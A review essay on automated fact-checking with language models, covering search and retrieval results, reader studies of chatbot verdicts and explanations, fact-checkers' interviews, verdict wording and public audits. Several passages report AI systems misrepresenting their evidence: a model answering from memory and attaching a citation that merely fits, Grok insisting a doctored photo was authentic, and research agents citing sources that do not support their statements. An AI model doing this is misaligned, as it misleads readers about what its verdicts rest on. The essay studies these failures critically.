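Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, found that web search greatly improved a model's verdicts on political claims. They took claims from PolitiFact, reduced the labels to true and false, and let the model search up to ten times. The table compares macro-F1 with and without searching.

| Model | No search | With search |
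|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4, 2023 version | 47.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 58.9% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1% | 71.3% |

The 20-point gain for the older GPT-4 is fragile because the test had 100 claims, of which only 11 were true. Without search, the model identified none of the true claims, and that alone lowered its score. The gain of nearly 13 points for the newer version is more convincing because it was measured on 588 claims.

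These results are compatible with those of Pavlíček and colleagues, because Tian and colleagues compared searching with not searching, while Pavlíček and colleagues compared searching again with searching once. Although the models could search ten times, they averaged only 1.1 to 1.7 searches per claim, so most of the benefit probably came from the first search. Searching also raised the newer GPT-4's score on FEVER only from 93.3% to 93.7%. The model could apparently judge most of those claims from memory.

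Some of the gain on political claims came from finding published verdicts. PolitiFact was by far the most frequent source in the searches. With that site blocked, the newer GPT-4 scored 66.9% using a different search engine, compared with 70.3% when the site was available and 58.9% without any search. Other fact-checking sites such as Snopes remained available, so published verdicts may have raised even the 66.9% score. The test also had no NEI label, so it didn't measure whether searching makes a model better at recognising when evidence is insufficient.

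Searching made several models less accurate on claims that didn't specify a speaker or a place, such as the claim about crime in "Midtown". Tian and colleagues suspect that the search returned pages about the wrong place, while models without search treated such claims as being about the United States, which was usually correct.

More recent tests also find that searching helps less than having the right document. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on PolitiFact's six ratings. Built-in web search brought moderate gains, but giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the test mostly measures whether a model can match a claim to an existing fact-check and copy the rating, which is useful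 only for claims that have already been checked.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because replacing retrieved evidence with reference evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. The drop that Pavlíček and colleagues saw in the full collections is consistent with this. Other studies do find some benefit from searching again. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a question-answering study by McCleary and Ghawaly in which accuracy rose over about the first three searches and then levelled off. *Verify as You Go* (2026), which describes a browser extension built on GPT-4, also reports gains from repeated searches when checking claims, with diminishing returns after the third round.

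Differences in model strength may explain some of the disagreement. Pavlíček and colleagues tested search control only with a 9-billion-parameter model. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the weakest model gained nothing from searching, while the GPT-4 models gained most. A stronger model may write better queries and recognise more reliably which fact is missing.

Developers can easily run the main diagnosis on their own systems by putting the reference evidence into the evidence set for a sample of claims and comparing the verdicts with those from a normal search. If accuracy rises a lot, the search or the collection needs work. Developers should also save the judge's verdict before any rule changes it. Otherwise, errors from a rule that overturns correct verdicts look like overcaution by the judge.

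## How readers respond to machine fact checks

A verdict of "supported" means the judge found that its passages support the claim, which may still be false. Most systems add citations so that readers can check the verdict themselves, but readers can't do this when the evidence is insufficient, even if the verdict is right.

Suppose the system misses the passage that puts Alder in France but still answers "supported" to the Acme claim, citing the sentence about Mira's birth in Alder. The verdict is right, because Mira was born in France. Readers who follow the citation find an unfamiliar town and no country, while the rest think that a source places the founder's birth in France. The system would have given the same answer and citation if Alder were in Belgium, so this correct verdict is no reason to trust its next one. Pavlíček and colleagues accordingly don't treat a correct label as proof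 of a valid finding in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*.

A careful reader can catch a citation that doesn't support its claim by reading the cited passage. It is much harder to notice when a model answers from memory and then adds a citation that fits. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) cites an experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which one open model, given altered documents, did this in up to 57% of cases.

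### Wrong and unsure verdicts from ChatGPT

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5 affect readers. They recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them all the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact check, to see ChatGPT's, or to choose whether to reveal ChatGPT's. They added a condition with human-written fact checks in 2024, about a year after the rest.

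ChatGPT had no web search, so its verdicts relied on what it had learned in training. An "unsure" verdict therefore reflected a gap in that knowledge rather than insufficient evidence in a set of passages.

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones scores 30 points. Compulsory fact checks from ChatGPT lowered average discernment by 4.5 points for belief and 0.4 for sharing, but neither change was statistically significant. Human-written checks raised it by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing.

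The difference in how readers responded to human and ChatGPT fact checks probably has more to do with accuracy and format than with who wrote them. The human checks opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, and mentioned whether the publisher was trustworthy. ChatGPT called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, so it could do little to raise belief in the other 17.

The average also hides opposite effects. The next table compares people who had to see ChatGPT's verdict with people who saw none.

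| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No clear change | +11 points |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No clear change | No clear change |
| True | False | 4 | −13 points | No clear change |
| False | False | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9 points | +10 points |

The last row has drawn attention because it suggests that an honest "unsure" can make people believe false news. But the result is based on two headlines, and could be due to something particular to them. Participants also seem to have taken "unsure" as a sign that a headline might be true, which is fairly sensible. ChatGPT called 22 of the 40 headlines false, so "unsure" was one of its milder verdicts, and 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. ChatGPT's wording may have contributed too, since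 its "unsure" replies often began by granting that the story was possible.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the belief data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting every "unsure" verdict as a mistake. When ChatGPT did give a definite verdict, it was right 21 times out of 25 (84%). Which figure matters depends on how readers respond to an "unsure" verdict, and the table suggests that they don't simply ignore it.

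When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact checks, those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. This doesn't show that the checks made people more likely to believe them, because people chose which headlines to check and may have chosen ones they already believed.

### A newer chatbot with web search

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) is the closest recent follow-up. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a live chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust in it again. The chatbot was GPT 5.1 with web search, set up to lean left or right, and it opened every reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". It was right on roughly 80–91% of headlines, depending on the version and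 on whether the headline was true.

| Chatbot's verdict | Trust in true headlines (study 1 / study 2) | Trust in false headlines (study 1 / study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

Unlike ChatGPT 3.5, this chatbot helped people on the whole. He and colleagues suggest that search, newer headlines and live conversation account for the difference. The chatbot's higher accuracy on true headlines is probably the largest factor. Some of that accuracy came from published verdicts, because the researchers told the chatbot to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible and had taken all the false headlines from such sites. A chatbot would do worse on a story that no one had checked yet.

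Wrong verdicts still did a lot of damage. When a chatbot called a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell by about as much as it would have risen if the chatbot had called it true. The chatbot's political slant made little difference, so distrust of a chatbot with opposing politics didn't protect readers from its errors.

A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, whereas "unsure" had raised belief in them in the earlier experiment. For true headlines, the two studies found opposite effects, and some of these shifts weren't statistically significant. Uncertain verdicts evidently affect readers' judgments, but not in a predictable direction. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again.

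### Explanations compared with passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether people check claims better with a model's explanation or with the passages the model had read. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims each. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote the explanations after reading ten retrieved passages.

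People judged claims correctly 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. The explanation looks like the better tool overall, but not when the claims are split by whether the explanation was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
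|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One argument for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Adding the passages helped only a little, and the improvement could be due to chance.

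If readers kept responding at the rates in the table, their average accuracy would be higher with explanations than with passages whenever the model is right more than about 70% of the time. This model was right 78% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, readers' accuracy would average 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. They would see fewer wrong explanations but would be no better at spotting one.

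For 37 of the 200 claims in the same experiment, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence that the annotators considered necessary. The model still gave the right answer on about 25 of these. Some of the passages may have settled the claim in another way, but where they didn't, a reader couldn't have confirmed the model's verdict from them. People who had only the passages did much worse on claims with missing evidence.

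One of the false claims was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The model listed nine tours, noted that the evidence mentioned no others, and concluded that the claim was "not supported". That is a "not enough information" (NEI) verdict, because the list may be incomplete. Si and colleagues allowed only true and false verdicts, so they counted this answer as a correct "false". One participant saw the answer along with the passages, found only a couple of tours mentioned, and judged the claim true.

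Later studies partly replicate these results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from science articles, using the full article, the three most relevant passages or a model's explanation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Explanations were quick to use, but people relied on them too much and caught fewer errors. The passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

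*CANDY* (2025) found a more favourable result with Chinese claims. It reports that people using a language model consistently did better than people using web search, although its table shows two exceptions in eight comparisons. The model's advantage was as large as 10.6 points on claims from before 2023, in the group that did worst with web search, but never more than 2 points on later claims. This would make sense if the model had memorised many of the older answers. People with both tools did best in all eight comparisons, which would not be expected from the 2023 experiment.

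A text's persuasiveness is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models were told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. The models could raise or lower belief in the theory, and people rated those that promoted it as more informative than those that argued against it. These models were allowed to lie, so the results don't show how ordinary fact-checkers behave.

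### Whether readers look at the evidence

A citation protects readers only if they open it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people clicked on sources in only 10–28% of cases. In the paper's own experiment, the evidence was one click away in the same window, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three never opened any.

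Each participant saw eight claims with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5-14B, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got neither. People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 39% of the wrong verdicts with verdict explanations, 32% with uncertainty explanations and 36% with neither. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

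The explanations in this experiment listed phrases in the evidence that matched or contradicted the claim, and some participants found them confusing. One explanation listed the words "never generate" in a headline as agreeing with the claim that a windmill could never generate the energy invested in building it, although the headline was denying that a professor had said this. A plain sentence naming the missing fact might work better, but the experiment didn't test one, so its results don't show that explaining uncertainty is useless.

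### What professional fact-checkers ask for

In interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists in mid-2024, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, asked what an automated tool would have to explain. The answers mostly concern how to check the tool's work:

- **Named evidence.** They want to see each source and the part of it that matters, preferably a primary source such as a court record or official statistics. Automated systems more often rely on news articles and Wikipedia.
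- **Steps they can repeat.** They want the search terms, the places searched and the reasons for choosing each source. One Polish fact-checker avoids paid AI-detection tools so that readers can run the same checks.
- **The reason for any doubt.** A percentage alone doesn't provide this. One participant asked what 65 means compared with 74, and another said that a bare score would make him "more sceptical, not less". He would welcome a score with a reason, for example that the author of a key report has often had papers retracted.
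- **What is missing.** When public documents don't settle a claim, fact-checkers contact officials or academics. A tool that names the missing fact tells them what to ask.

Ten people is a small sample, and interviews record what people want rather than what makes them more accurate. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations helped members of the public identify false information but didn't help journalists. Still, the first two requests would let a professional catch the Acme error in about a minute.

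### Wording an uncertain verdict

Three of the ten fact-checkers had abandoned claims they couldn't settle. Others publish such claims with all the evidence they found, because "the lack of information is also information", as one put it. It can show that a much-repeated statement has no good data behind it.

Here are three ways to report the Acme claim when the passage about Alder's location is missing.

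| Wording | What the reader can tell from it |
|---|---|
| "Not enough information." | The system reached no verdict. The reader can't tell whether it found nothing at all or lacked one fact |
| "Supported, 62% certain." | The system leans towards the claim, for unknown reasons |
| "Undecided. Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, according to the two sources below. Neither gives Alder's country. Three searches of Wikipedia for Alder's location on 5 December found nothing." | Which parts have support, what is missing, where the system looked and what to look up next |

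The third wording meets most of the fact-checkers' requests. It also makes the verdict easy to correct, because anyone who knows where Alder is can finish the check. None of the experiments above compared it with a bare label, so its effect on ordinary readers is uncertain. A useful test would measure whether readers believe the claim and whether they can name the missing fact afterwards.

The wording of a verdict probably affects how readers interpret it. "Unverifiable" suggests that nobody could settle the claim, when the system may have run only one poor search. "No evidence found" may sound like "false", even if the system only briefly checked ten web pages. Opening with "it is possible that" sounds like mild support for the claim.

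Some organisations, including Pagella Politica in Italy and Full Fact in Britain, publish verdicts of a sentence or more instead of one word. This lets them say which part of a claim is wrong. A Polish fact-checker who favours the approach warned that longer verdicts leave room for loaded verbs. Readers may still remember only the word "true" or "false", so fact-checkers should avoid both words in a long verdict on a claim they leave unresolved.

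### Public cases and audits

Millions of people now check claims with general assistants that weren't designed as fact-checkers. In September 2026, an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok, the chatbot built into X, repeatedly called the picture authentic and defended details such as the utensils in Elon Musk's hand. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. The news site Gizmodo exposed the alteration by comparing the picture with the original from the Getty photo agency.

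Plausible details within the picture were not enough to justify calling it authentic without outside evidence. Copilot's decision to abstain is harder to judge. It was correct if Copilot hadn't found the Getty original, but a better search might have found it and settled the question. The report doesn't establish what each assistant had retrieved, and one photograph is too little evidence to rank them.

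In a broader test published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating, both before and after it had written about them. Multiple models repeated misinformation at both stages. Before Full Fact's article appeared, abstaining may often have been the right response. Afterwards, an assistant that still got the claim wrong had either failed to find the published refutation or failed to use it.

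*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) audited the citations of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with sources. The factual accuracy of their cited statements was 39–59% for OpenAI's models, 45–49% for Google's, 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced these. Agents with more citations were less accurate, so a long list of references does not show that the evidence is sufficient. The paper attributes this pattern to the difficulty of keeping many sources apart, but it compared models from only three companies, and other differences between the models could explain it equally well.

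Even a correct link can mislead readers about how much the assistant read. *PaperAsk* (2025) gave chat assistants the web address of a scientific paper and asked them to check claims against it. The assistants failed on 12–18% of the checks through their ordinary web interfaces, but on 1–3% when the researchers supplied the full text. They often stopped reading before they reached the relevant part. A reader who sees the paper cited will assume that the assistant read all of it, so a fact check that lists what was searched should also say how much of each document the judge received.
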